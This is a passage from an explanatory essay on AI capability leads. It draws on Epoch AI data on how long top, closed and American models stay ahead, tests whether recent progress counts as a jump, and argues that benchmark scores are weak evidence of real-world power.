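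Larger groups of developers have had longer leads. Epoch AI found that open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K2.6, with a score of about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google released a closed model with a score of 153. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months.

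| Lead | Typical length | Equivalent if progress were ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Top model over its successor | 7 weeks | 1.3 years |
| Closed models over open models | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| American models over Chinese models | 7 months | 5.8 years |

The last column is based on the idea, which Patel credited to Gwern, of fitting a century of change into a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the coalition's victory over Iraq. The current average leads are much shorter, equivalent to four to six years of ordinary progress, but they could still decide a contest in which the weaker side had no nuclear weapons or other strong deterrent.

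Followers might speed up as well. If AI helped them copy ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would shrink to three weeks and give the leader no more advantage than seven months does today. The size of the advantage therefore depends on whether AI speeds up invention more than imitation. Imitation may be slower than invention if followers have to build chip factories and power stations, but copying software could be very quick.

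Patel also gave a reason to doubt that countries would keep overtaking one another in different technologies. Railways and missiles both depend on a broad industrial economy, so a country that is behind in one may be behind in most others. That would make such a period less chaotic than Gwern suggested, but it could also leave one country ahead in everything.

### A fast rise that was not a jump

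Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that work through a problem in steps before they answer.

Progress between August 2025 and April 2026 was close to the newer trend. In Epoch AI's table of models, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 the following April, a gain of 9.35 points in 259 days. At 15 points a year, that gain would have taken about 228 days. Progress was therefore about a month slower than expected, and it doesn't count as a jump by AI Impacts' method. Each score is uncertain by several points, so a month's difference is well within the margin of error.

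AI Impacts' test for sudden progress may suit AI badly because it measures jumps against the existing trend, which is already steep. Even a moderate jump, equal to ten years of progress on that trend, would require a gain of 150 points at once. AI could therefore change a great deal in a year without passing the test. Smooth progress also does not rule out dominance, since the Spaniards and the Thule displaced or conquered others without a sudden advance.

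Scores on a single test can seem to rise much more abruptly. Suppose the best scores in five successive years are 2, 12.5, 50, 87.5 and 98 per cent. Anyone following the percentages will see a modest gain, then two much larger ones, then another modest one.

But percentages can make steady improvement look abrupt. If *q* is the share of the test that a system gets right, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) measures progress more evenly on tasks of similar difficulty. On that scale the five scores are about −3.89, −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 3.89, so the gain is about the same every year. A steep rise on one test is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough.

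### Why test scores do not measure power

Unlike a test, a real conflict involves an opponent who adapts. If a model's owner uses it to find weaknesses in computer systems, the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can repair them, perhaps with a model only a few months older. Seven weeks might be long enough to break into many networks but not to conquer a country that can recover or retaliate.

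The value of a point also varies, because one more may be decisive at a threshold and useless elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if progress accelerates.

Power also depends on how many copies a developer can run and what those copies can control. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many computers, that company has an advantage. Customers may also take years to use the AI they buy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

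Finally, public rankings are weak evidence about unreleased models. A company's released models might lead by only a few weeks even if its best unreleased system is a year ahead. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their training methods improve. Governments would also need to know how much computing power each developer controls and how long its rivals take to copy a particular ability.
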